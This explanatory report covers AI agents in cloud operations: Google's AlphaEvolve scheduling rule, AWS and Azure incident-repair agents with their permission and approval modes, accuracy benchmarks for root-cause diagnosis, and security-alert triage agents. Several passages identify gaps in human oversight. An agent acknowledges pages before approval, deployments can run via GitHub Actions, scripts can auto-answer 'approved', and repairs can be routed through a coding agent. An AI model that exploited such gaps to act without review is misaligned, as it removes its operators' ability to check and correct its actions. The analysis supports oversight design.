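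Google also recovers capacity by allocating more resources to a machine's tasks than the machine has. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes how to predict a machine's total peak use, which is usually lower than the sum of its tasks' limits because the tasks don't all peak together. On production machines, this increased usable processor capacity by 10–16%.

### A rule written by AI

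Even with good limits, a scheduler can waste capacity by filling machines unevenly. A machine with 18 free processor cores and almost no free memory can't take another ordinary job, so its cores are stranded. Google reduced this waste with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models keep rewriting a program while automatic tests pick out the best versions. The resulting rule, published in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives each machine a score:

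score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.5, so it scores −3. A machine with 20 cores and 10 GB free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8, so it scores about −9. Borg therefore favors the first machine, where the job would leave 2 cores and 8 GB free for other jobs. On the second, it would leave 18 cores but only 2 GB.

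Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator and on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used, then deployed it everywhere. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

AlphaEvolve's role ended before the scheduling rule went live. Google's cooling system and Autopilot keep making new decisions from new data, so people can review the limits on those decisions and the results, but not each decision in advance. With AlphaEvolve, engineers could read the whole formula and work through cases like the one above. Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand, predict and debug. The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a poor score can waste space but can't put a job on a machine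 without room for it. People still don't review each placement, just as they didn't under the older rule.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve elsewhere in its infrastructure. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one-year results for AlphaEvolve* reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to improve the rules for what to keep in a cache, work that can take people months. It also cut excess writes by Google's Spanner database by 20%. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

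### What operators do not disclose

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Google and Meta, and much of it is old. Gamble and Gao wrote of "multiple" data centers but gave no number, and the 48% figure for Autopilot dates from 2020. Meta said in 2024 that it was extending its cooling controller to existing data centers, but did not say how many had it. Google Cloud still gives customers the original 0.7% figure for the scheduling rule. Comparable production measurements from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba are harder to find.

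Outsiders can't be sure what kind of model runs Google's data-center cooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify it as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, say their reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. This is good evidence about the general method, but it doesn't reveal the model or its current settings.

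The announcements also don't report how often the safeguards were used. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but don't say how many settings the local check rejected or how often operators took back control. Meta reports that temperatures in its pilot stayed within limits, but not whether anyone had to intervene to keep them there.

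## How AI agents in cloud consoles diagnose and repair incidents

An agent that repairs cloud incidents has to work out which of a customer's many resources is at fault, and it may have access to most of the cloud's commands. Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents that start investigating when an alarm goes off, often before an engineer has looked at it, and both agents can now carry out repairs. Amazon's agent needs a person to approve every change to a cloud resource, while Microsoft's can make changes without approval if the customer allows it.

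### From chat assistants to operations agents

In 2024, the AI in a cloud console was mostly a chat window. Amazon Q, Microsoft Copilot in Azure and Google's Gemini Cloud Assist answered typed questions, such as why a server was refusing connections, and suggested commands. An engineer had to notice the problem, ask about it and decide what to do with the answer, which is L1 on Zhao and colleagues' scale.

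AWS released a public preview of AWS DevOps Agent on 2 December 2025 and made it generally available on 31 March 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), a monitoring alarm, a ticket or a message from another program can start an investigation without a person prompting it. At first the agent recommended repairs but didn't make them, and AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions, which put it at L2. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent could make changes from 25 August 2026. By early December AWS had renamed it AWS Ops Agent and extended it to checking code changes before release.

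Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineers, also became generally available in March 2026. It had more authority from the start, since customers could let it act on its own.

Google took a more cautious approach when it added investigations to Gemini Cloud Assist in 2025. An engineer could start an investigation from an error message. The assistant would then search logs and configurations, list possible causes and suggest fixes, but in that version the engineer still made the repair.

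### A memory alarm at 3:47 a.m.

Microsoft explains its agent with a hypothetical incident. At 3:47 a.m. PagerDuty, a service that alerts on-call staff, reports high memory use on a program called prod-api. The agent acknowledges the alert, so PagerDuty shows that someone is dealing with it. It queries the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed for about two hours and reached 94%. It checks the release records and finds no recent release. Finally, it searches its notes on past incidents and finds that a restart fixed a similar problem on 15 January.

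The agent posts its evidence in the incident's discussion thread and proposes a restart, with buttons to approve or deny it. After someone approves, the agent restarts the program, sees that memory use has fallen to 42% and reports the incident resolved.

The example is meant to show what the agent can do while the engineer sleeps, but in this mode the agent can't restart anything until someone presses the button.

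The diagnosis is also incomplete. Memory that climbs steadily and drops after a restart suggests a leak like the payment service's, which a restart doesn't fix. If memory was also near 42% when it started to climb at 1:30, and it grows at the same pace after the restart, it will be back at 94% shortly after six. The problem came back after the January incident, which also suggests that a restart isn't a lasting fix. The agent treats that incident as evidence for the repair, but an experienced engineer might take it as a reason to look for a more permanent one.

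A restart may still be the right first step at that hour, because it restores the service quickly and the team can look for the leak in the morning. But the team then needs to keep the incident open, or at least assign someone a follow-up task. The example also checks only memory, whereas Zhao and colleagues would want evidence that users were getting answers at normal speed before calling the service recovered.

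Microsoft's example doesn't show the agent weighing competing explanations. The evidence would fit a memory leak in an old release, a rise in traffic, or a cache filling as designed. Two more queries would help distinguish them. If traffic was flat between 1:30 and 3:47, a rise in traffic isn't the cause. If memory levels off at 95% every night without slowing the program, the program may be working normally and the alarm threshold may be badly chosen.

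AWS says its agent shows the hypotheses it has explored, along with its observations and conclusion, and that engineers can steer it while it runs. Since October, engineers have also been able to fork an investigation, starting a second line of inquiry from any point in the first without changing the original. AWS's *Document history* records the addition in November of a faster agent that works alongside the main one and shows a preliminary cause. This may save time, but a team that acts on the preliminary cause loses the benefit of the main agent's slower check.

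The agent also needs a record of how a customer's resources depend on each other. AWS (2026) describes how its agent maps these resources and their connections, then uses the map to decide where to look. The map matters most in large organizations. AWS quotes an engineer at the bank Capital One who says a single customer login touches hundreds of components that many different teams manage. Each team normally has its own Agent Space, which sets which accounts and tools the agent can reach and which staff can use it. In December 2026 AWS introduced links between these spaces, so an investigation can involve another team's agent without giving everyone access to everything.

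Agents also decide whether a ticket needs its own investigation. AWS's triage agent attaches tickets it identifies as duplicates to the main investigation, and AWS says attached tickets don't start new investigations. This saves a lot of repeated work when one broken database sets off 50 alarms. But if the agent wrongly attaches a ticket about a separate fault, that fault may go uninvestigated until someone notices it.

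### Azure's two questions: access and approval

In Azure, permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and run modes separately determine whether it has to ask before changing them.

Every agent in Azure SRE Agent gets a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for the software so that it doesn't need a person's password. An administrator assigns roles to that identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer chooses one of two permission levels when creating an agent. Reader lets the agent inspect resources, while Privileged also lets it change the kinds of resource it finds in the groups the customer has selected. The customer can widen or narrow the agent's access, from a single resource to a whole subscription, Azure's unit of billing and administration. Microsoft recommends subscription-wide write access only for development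 and testing.

For approval, there are two main run modes. In Review mode the agent proposes a change to Azure and waits. In Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. (Microsoft also mentions a read-only mode for agents that only monitor.) The two settings combine as follows when the agent wants to change something:

| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Its identity has permission** | Asks for approval, then makes the change | Makes the change immediately |
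| **Its identity lacks permission** | Asks an administrator to lend permission | Asks an administrator to lend permission |

An agent therefore changes Azure resources without a person's agreement only if it has write permission and runs in Autonomous mode. A Reader agent switched to Autonomous mode still couldn't restart prod-api, so it would stop at 3:47 and wait for an administrator.

An administrator can lend an agent permission through what Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. The agent first tries the command with its own identity. If Azure denies it, the button in the thread changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions", according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*. When an administrator presses the button, the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials, and the result shows who approved it. The command still fails if the administrator lacks permission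 to run it. Afterwards the agent goes back to its own identity. Ordinary users can see the request but can't grant it.

This lets a team keep its agent at Reader level and still use it for repairs. The drawback is that a tired administrator may have far more permissions than the team would ever give the agent permanently, and can lend it some of them with one click.

A new agent starts in Review mode with Reader access, but Microsoft sets the default to Autonomous for each scheduled task and each incident response plan, the set of instructions for handling a type of incident. The agent's own setting applies only where a plan or task has none. A team could accept the default when it writes a plan, give the agent write access a month later to save time, and end up with unreviewed changes in production that no one deliberately chose to allow.

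Microsoft's advice is stricter than its defaults. It recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before moving the ones the team always approves to Autonomous mode. A fault that occurs once a week would give the team two to four examples in that time. I would want more before letting an agent restart a payment service without approval, especially since a restart can look successful and leave the fault in place.

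### What the approval buttons leave out

Even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send an email, post in a chat channel or query an outside data source without asking. Customers who want a check on those actions must add their own rules, which run before or after the agent uses a particular tool.

Some of these actions have greater consequences than sending an email. In the 3:47 example, the agent acknowledges the PagerDuty alert before anyone approves anything. An acknowledgment normally stops PagerDuty from calling the next person on the list. If the agent then posts its proposal to a thread that nobody is watching, it may have stopped the calls without bringing the incident closer to repair.

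The agent can also start workflows in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and releases software. Because starting one isn't an Azure operation, a workflow that deploys a new version could apparently start without an approval button, even though it might affect customers more than a restart would. Whether it needs approval depends on how the team has set up the workflow and any extra checks.

Whichever level a customer chooses, Microsoft's setup also gives the agent a role that can acknowledge and close Azure's monitoring alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription. The name "Reader" is therefore slightly misleading, because an agent at that level can't restart a server but has permission to close an alert about it. Microsoft doesn't specify in its description of run modes whether a person must approve closing an alert.

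Other limits apply in every mode. The agent refuses to run commands that delete or remove resources, and it refuses all commands for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and encryption keys. It also can't change a resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. These blocks prevent some of the worst mistakes, but an agent can still cause an outage without deleting anything, for example by reducing a service to zero running copies.

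Apart from those blocks, Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its identity has permission to run. One of Microsoft's examples is a command that assigns roles, which can give a person or program more access. The ordinary Contributor role doesn't allow assigning roles, but an administrator could give the agent's identity a role that does.

This makes Autonomous mode hard to place on the five-level scale. L4 limits an agent to an approved list of reversible actions, and a customer can get close to that by writing a custom role that permits only restarts and scaling. An autonomous agent with broad Contributor access has more freedom than L4 describes, because it can choose any change its role allows, subject to the deletion block.

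### What AWS's agent may change itself

AWS gave its agent the ability to make changes later, and with more restrictions. The agent can only read by default. To let it make changes, a customer must create a separate role and turn on a setting. AWS calls these changes "directed actions" because an operator has to request them.

The ready-made role permits every operation on every resource except in nine services that deal mainly with accounts, identities and credentials, according to the policy printed in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026). An operation that the role permits must also be on a list that AWS maintains, and an operator must approve it. AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on that resource.

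Takayama tried this in August with two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule. The role would have allowed the change, but the agent couldn't make it because adding a firewall rule wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, the application had lost a network route. The agent asked permission to create the route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

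The two staged faults show that the agent can recommend repairs it can't carry out, and that a customer can't tell from the role alone which repairs are available. They provide little evidence of how often the agent's repairs work.

The agent also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and the operator approves. It won't delete resources such as servers, storage or databases, or alter the permission boundaries that limit it. And it won't start a server or program that has its own role, because that server or program might then do things the agent can't. Where possible, it explains how a person can do the job by hand.

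For everything else, the agent writes a plan. AWS's examples include rolling back a release that overloads a database, raising a limit on simultaneous requests and adding a check on message size. Changing a limit may take a single command, but the message check needs new code, so the agent can write a specification for a programmer or a coding agent. Since November, customers have also been able to let the agent take more actions in GitHub, ServiceNow and similar tools. In December, AWS documented how to run a repair plan one stage at a time in chat, stop it partway and roll back its changes. The agent checks that each action is safe to apply and afterwards confirms that the problem is gone.

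Customers can build a way around the approval step. AWS describes a setup in which a finished repair plan automatically goes to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which edits the customer's code and pushes the changes to the code repository. The operations agent doesn't break its rules because it hasn't changed any cloud resource. But if the customer's release system deploys new code automatically, the repair could reach production without anyone approving it, unless a programmer has to accept the code first.

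The approval is also just a message, in a format specified by AWS's *ApprovalAction*. The agent pauses, sends a request, and resumes when it receives either "approved" or "rejected". A customer could probably write a script that always answers "approved". AWS's log would then show an operator's account behind each decision, even though no person had reviewed any of them. A hurried approval by a person may not be much better, but that problem applies to human review in general, not just to AWS.

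AWS is also working on ways to make such clicks unnecessary. At its conference on 1 December 2026, it released a preview of AWS Greenlight, which turns a customer's rules for an agent into formal logic and proves that the agent can't break them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Such proofs could make unreviewed actions safer by covering cases that nobody thought to test. But they can't show whether an allowed action is the right repair, so an agent could still restart prod-api every two hours if the customer's rules allowed it.

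### The providers compared

| Product | Default authority | Greatest authority available | Who approves changes | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigates and recommends | Makes supported changes after approval, but no deletions | An operator, for each change | A journal of reasoning steps and actions, plus AWS's activity log, which identifies the approver |
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigates and proposes, with Reader access | Makes most changes its role allows without asking, but no deletions or Key Vault commands | An agent administrator in Review mode, nobody in Autonomous mode | The identity used, the command, the time, the reason and the result |
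| Gemini Cloud Assist, 2025 version | Investigates and recommends | The same | The engineer who makes the repair | The saved investigation |

AWS's agent moved from L2 to L3 on the scale in August 2026. Azure's can operate at L2 or higher, depending on two settings that different people in the same company may control. A company that says only that it uses an AI agent for operations therefore reveals very little about what the agent is allowed to do.

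The logs make it possible to reconstruct events afterwards. Azure records the diagnosis that led to each action, and AWS keeps the agent's reasoning steps. But the agent produces both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so if it blamed the wrong component, the log will contain a clear and detailed reason for the wrong repair.

### How much faster repairs are

When AWS made its agent generally available, it said customers and partners in the preview had reported up to 75% lower mean time to resolution (the average time from the start of an incident to its end). They also reported 80% faster investigations and a 94% success rate in finding the root cause. The 75% is a best result, not an average. AWS didn't say in the announcement how many incidents the figures cover, who decided whether a cause was correct, or how long similar incidents took without the agent.

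Western Governors University, an online university with more than 191,000 students, used an AI agent to resolve a service disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, a reduction of 77%. The agent traced the fault to the configuration of one function and found internal documentation that staff hadn't known about. This benefit is believable because searching neglected documents is tedious for people and easy for software. However, the 77% reduction compares a measured time with a rough estimate, and the university reported only one incident.

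The other case comes from Zenchef, which makes restaurant software. Most of its engineers were busy with a company hackathon when a customer-facing problem came up, so the team gave it to the agent. The investigation took 20–30 minutes, compared with the one to two hours AWS says it would have taken by hand. AWS calls this a reduction of roughly 75%, though those ranges allow anything from 50% to 83%. The figure covers only the investigation, and an engineer still had to fix the problem.

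AWS has published two versions of what the agent found. In the announcement, the cause was a mistake in the access permissions of a server that hosted GitHub. On the product page in December 2026, it was a new version of the company's code that couldn't handle an unfamiliar value in the database. The hackathon, the times and the customer's quotation are the same in both. Either at least one version is wrong or they describe different incidents with the same numbers, so they're a poor basis for a claim about accuracy.

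Both cases date from before the agent could change anything, so they measure faster diagnosis followed by human repair. Letting the agent make the change might save a few more minutes. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, an engineer spends five minutes investigating and another ten finding the right console page, confirming the change and checking that it worked. In Review mode, waking an administrator could easily use up the ten minutes saved.

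A convincing test would randomly assign similar incidents to teams with and without the agent and time each one from the alarm until users had normal service again. It would also count how many faults came back within a week, because an agent could restore service quickly by restarting everything without fixing the cause. None of the vendors' published figures comes from such a test. Independent researchers have measured how often these agents find the right cause, mostly on faults the researchers created.

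## How accurate cloud incident agents are

To measure how often an agent finds the right cause, researchers test it on faults with known causes, which they take from old incidents or create by breaking a system on purpose. In one large 2026 study of deliberate faults, the best agent named the faulty service 90% of the time. On other tests, the best agents often get about half the cases right or fewer. Few studies check whether the agent can also repair the fault.

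### Replays, test systems and production trials

In a replay, the agent gets the records of a past failure and has to name the cause. Replays are inexpensive and let researchers run many agents on the same cases, but they can't test whether a repair works. Archives of real incidents also leave out faults that nobody noticed or wrote up.

In a live test system, researchers run a working application with simulated users and inject a fault. The agent can then change the system, and software checks whether users are getting answers again. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers 90 such problems. One of them gives a hotel-booking application a 50-millisecond time limit and up to 30 retries, then briefly overloads its processors under heavy traffic. After the overload ends, the repeated requests keep the application from recovering, much as in the payment example. Injected faults may still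 be cleaner than natural ones, and an agent may learn to recognize them.

A production trial uses real incidents as they happen, so it is slow and often small. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a trial of an agent that proposed changes to a team's runbooks. The trial ran for two eight-week phases, with eight engineers taking weekly turns on call. Each engineer had only about one turn per phase, so one bad week could change the result.

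Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for a system by the strongest test it has been through:

| Grade | Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: concept | None | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1: benchmark | Public or constructed data, including injected faults | How systems compare on the same cases | How they handle natural failures |
| E2: production replay | Records of real past incidents | The system copes with realistic cases | How it would do without hindsight |
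| E3: deployment or user study | Real users, or live incidents | People use the system | Whether incidents end better |
| E4: controlled outcome | A comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | The system improves outcomes | Whether other actions would work as well |

A grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers tested. RCACopilot, a diagnostic assistant, has data-gathering software that runs in production, but that is not evidence that its language model diagnoses live incidents correctly.

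### The audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 published systems that use language models and classified each by the strongest authority it exercised in a test, rather than by what its design might allow. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated with read access, and two could change the systems they worked on. The table counts each system under its best evidence.

| Authority | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | Total |
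|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises (L1) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Investigates with read access (L2) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Makes changes after approval (L3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes pre-approved changes itself (L4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 22 |

More than half the systems have some evidence from deployment or users, but nearly all of it concerns advice and investigation. Neither of the two systems that could make changes has controlled evidence from production. The only E4 case in the wider literature is Narya, the failure predictor described earlier.

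The audit covers research published up to August 2026 and leaves out marketing claims, so it can't show what share of agents in commercial use can make changes. For example, it contains no L3 system, although AWS's agent began making approved changes that month. Azure's agent could already make changes without approval.

### Research systems that can make changes

One of the two systems with write access is Nissist, which works from Microsoft's troubleshooting guides. A language model breaks the guides into small steps, each with a purpose, an action and links from the possible results to the next step (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Nissist*). For example, if an engineer reports a lost connection between two services, Nissist finds the matching step and runs a query on the network monitor. If the readings are mostly zero, it checks whether other groups of machines have the same problem.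 It continues until the incident ends or it reaches an action it can't carry out, which it hands to the engineer.

An and colleagues had 20 on-call engineers work on five incidents, partly by hand and partly with Nissist. Nissist handled the simpler incidents without human help in 77.19% of attempts and the harder ones in 52.63%. It cut the time to mitigate the simpler ones by 98.93%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's design. Twenty engineers handling five incidents each, split evenly between the two methods, would make 50 attempts with Nissist, but a rate of 77.19% requires at least 57. An and colleagues' worked example consists of queries, which change nothing, and they describe no way to undo an action that makes an incident worse.

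STRATUS, the other system, divides the work among several agents. Some detect and diagnose the fault, one repairs it, and another can reverse the repair. After each attempt, STRATUS checks whether the alerts have cleared and the application is healthy. If the attempt made things worse, STRATUS reverses it and can try something else. Chen et al. (2025), in *STRATUS*, call this property Transactional No-Regression. On two sets of injected faults, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. That ratio could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 50% to 75%.

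The guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the system during the repair, each undo restores the earlier state, and the risk from any one attempt stays within a limit. The first condition is difficult to meet in a working cloud, where autoscalers and engineers make changes all day. Even a perfect undo can't complete a payment that failed while the bad repair was in place.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which the audit did not cover, describes a newer design that restricts repairs before they run. One agent diagnoses the problem with read-only access, and another writes a repair plan using only seven kinds of action. Ordinary software then checks the plan's scope and looks for conflicts. If the plan is rejected, the agent receives an explanation of which rule the plan broke and gets up to three attempts.

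According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review from November, the evidence for practices such as reversible agent actions still comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### How often agents find the cause

Some tests give the model only a written description of the incident. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the answer, then asked eight models for the cause and the repair based on a title and a short summary. The models had no logs and no way to investigate.

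For 125 incidents, the researchers checked by hand the answers from three of the models: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The cause was right in 26.4% of answers and the repair was right in 25.87%. Only seven of the 375 answers about causes were right in every detail.

Tran and colleagues scored the answers of all eight models, including GPT-5.2, by how closely their wording and meaning matched the engineers' reports. These scores can be misleading. In one incident, Google customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model attributed the problem to a fault in "the backend service, API, or database" and still scored well, because it repeated the incident summary's description of the failed uploads. The causes GPT-4.1 gave scored 80–82 out of 100 for similarity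 of meaning, but only 27% were correct. An engineer who had only the summary of the Google incident would also have had to guess, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate an agent that can read the logs would be.

Agents that can look things up sometimes do much better. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on recorded data from 500 injected faults in a train-ticket application. All nine used the model Qwen 3.5 Plus and named the right service between 42.6% and 79.6% of the time. Every agent built for fault diagnosis scored below every general-purpose one. Switching one of the best agents to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0% and its cost from $0.21 to $4.64 per incident.

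Lu and colleagues also asked each agent to draw how the fault had spread from one service to the next. Even when agents named the right service, their average score for these links never exceeded 0.67 out of 1. An agent would get that score if the fault had spread along six links and it drew six links but got four right. There was a similar gap on OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues describe, where agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%.

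*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on two other sets of recorded failures, OpenRCA and RCAEval, and all scored well below 90%. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, did best with an average of 51.2%. It scored 44.9% on OpenRCA alone, where the best result was 11.34% when researchers introduced the benchmark in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, averaged 26.8%. Claude Code and the agent that reached 90% had scored almost the same with Qwen in the test by Lu and colleagues, so most of the gap between 90% and 26.8% probably comes from differences in the cases.

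*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that a company could run on its own machines. The models received ready-made alerts and a map of the system in 48,000 trials, which covered 300 faults in two applications. The best model's first answer named both the right component and the right type of fault 31% of the time in the simpler application and 3.5% in the other.

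| Study | What the agent gets | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Title and summary of a real incident | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, distilled DeepSeek-R1 (hand-checked) | 26.4% of causes, 25.87% of repairs |
| Riddell and colleagues | Prepared alerts and a system map | Llama 3.2 and 3.3, Qwen 3 (two sizes), Command R+, distilled DeepSeek-R1 | At best 31% and 3.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Recorded measurements, logs and request traces | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3–51.2% with general-purpose agents |
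| Lu and colleagues | Recorded data from injected faults | Qwen 3.5 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6–79.6%, and 90.0% with Sonnet |
| Clark and colleagues | A live test system | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 38.1–72.6% of causes, 40.4–78.5% of repairs |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so today's best agents would probably score higher. It is hard to predict how much higher, because one model can score 27% on some faults and 90% on others.

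### How diagnoses go wrong

Agents often mistake a symptom for the cause because the symptom is more dramatic. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that investigated slow responses and blamed one machine's network errors, whose counter had jumped more than any other measurement. That counter always fluctuated under load. The real cause was a program that had run out of processor capacity, but its reading had risen by a smaller amount, from almost nothing.

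Human engineers make this mistake too. At a large cloud provider that Huang and colleagues studied, an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The cause was a different program, whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer wrote down the lesson and quickly solved a similar incident six days later. Huang and colleagues built software that lets general-purpose agents keep such lessons, and average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

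Settling early on one cause is another common failure. Riddell and colleagues defined 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of their trials. Correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common when a model:

- fixed on its first idea
- repeated itself without making progress
- chose its evidence arbitrarily
- kept a belief that later evidence contradicted

The bad reasoning may not cause all of the difference, since a difficult fault could lead to both bad reasoning and a wrong answer.

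Stronger models seem to fail differently from weaker ones. Lu and colleagues read all 154 wrong diagnoses by one agent, 104 when it ran on Qwen and 50 when it ran on Sonnet. With Qwen, the agent often failed to collect evidence. It never compared the incident with a healthy period in 51.9% of its failures, against 26.0% with Sonnet. With Sonnet, the agent more often had the evidence but misread it. In 86.0% of its failures with Sonnet, it misunderstood what a measurement showed about a service, for example by confusing the service that sent a request with the one that received it. With both models, the agent sometimes took missing data as a sign of health, which is dangerous because a crashed program may record no errors.

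Giving an agent more time or data doesn't reliably help. In the study by Lu and colleagues, failed investigations took more steps on average than successful ones. Riddell and colleagues found that removing the records of individual requests often improved the answers, apparently because the models had trouble working through them.

Lu and colleagues turned their list of failures into checks that an agent makes before it starts and before it commits to an answer, and added a summary of the available data. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. With the checks, agents collected more of the evidence they needed, but didn't misread measurements significantly less often.

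Results also vary between runs. On one set of 400 incidents, an agent without the checks found the cause in 43.5% of single runs, but when given five runs per incident, it found the cause at least once for 62.3% of incidents. A team therefore can't assume that an agent that has solved a fault once will solve it again.

### From diagnosis to repair

Suppose an agent diagnoses 90% of incidents correctly, and its repair works in 90% of those cases. It then resolves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of incidents. Out of every 100 incidents, it misdiagnoses ten and diagnoses another nine correctly but fails to repair them. If it found the cause 94% of the time, the rate AWS reported, and its repairs worked equally often, it would still resolve only about 85%.

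This calculation assumes that a wrong diagnosis never leads to a working repair, which isn't quite true. In tests by Clark and colleagues, each agent submitted a diagnosis and then a repair. A language model judged the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and software checked whether the fault was gone and the application had recovered. The best repair score was 78.5%, but no agent diagnosed more than 72.6% of problems correctly, so the agent with the best repair score must have fixed at least 5.9% of all problems after a diagnosis that was marked wrong. It may have understood most of the fault but left out a detail, or its repair may have worked for a reason it hadn't identified. If one in five wrong diagnoses still led to a working repair, the total in the first example would rise from 81% to 83%.

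Harm from bad repairs can outweigh such gains. If each of the 81 successful repairs saves half an hour, the agent saves about 40 hours. If four of the 19 failures each take a healthy service down for ten hours, they cancel that saving, but the success rate is still 81%. Zhao and colleagues therefore want tests of repairs to count side effects and failed rollbacks as well as recoveries.

They also want researchers to report how many incidents an agent attempted. An agent that attempts only the 50 easiest of 100 incidents and fixes 45 has a 90% success rate, but people still have to resolve the other 55.

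## How AI agents triage and investigate security alerts

A security triage agent takes an alert, looks up related activity and decides whether someone needs to investigate further. Some commercial agents can also close the alerts they judge harmless. Nearly all alerts are harmless, so an agent can be right almost every time and still miss a large share of the attacks.

### From an alert to a verdict

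Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an agent called the Companion, which they built for the SOC of a large university. For an alert about traffic to a suspicious outside address, the Companion consults four kinds of system:

1. Threat-intelligence services show whether anyone has reported the outside address as malicious.
2. The SIEM shows which address inside the university exchanged data with it around the time of the alert.
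3. The university's network records show which device was using that inside address, since devices borrow addresses temporarily.
4. The device register shows who owns the device.

Each search depends on the result of the one before. The Companion then drafts a report with its assessment, the evidence and a recommended action, and an analyst closes or escalates the ticket.

Whether an alert is harmless often depends on local facts. Some alerts at the university concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The Companion labeled 15 of these alerts uncertain. Analysts closed them as harmless because students there often set up such tunnels, a fact that none of the Companion's tools could provide.

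An agent that checks reported emails needs different tools. If a colleague of the accountant reports the same email with the fake login page, Microsoft's agent analyzes the text, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, examines screenshots and searches other security data for related activity. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious, and closes the alert if it judges the report a false alarm.

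### Which agents may close alerts

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of Security Copilot, triages alerts in the company's Defender security products. It starts whenever a supported alert appears. According to Microsoft, the version for reported emails was generally available by May 2026, and a preview covered more than 50 kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert, including password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The agent's listed permissions let it read security data and change the status of alerts, but don't include cutting off a device or account.

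| Agent | What it produces | Who closes a harmless alert |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent | A verdict and an explanation | The agent |
| Agents in Microsoft's managed service, Defender Experts | A verdict, a summary and repair steps | Microsoft's analysts review the agents' work |
| Google's Alert Triage and Investigation Agent | A verdict and an explanation | A person makes the final decision |
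| The university's Companion | A draft report | An analyst |

Google's agent gathers evidence and decodes disguised scripts without supervision, according to Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*. CrowdStrike announced a triage feature for its Charlotte AI assistant in February 2025 and said customers could limit what the feature decides automatically.

Microsoft's agent closes alerts without an analyst approving each verdict beforehand, though an analyst can reverse the verdict later. Microsoft says that in most organizations more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms. If employees report 200 emails a day, the agent might close about 180 of them without prior review.

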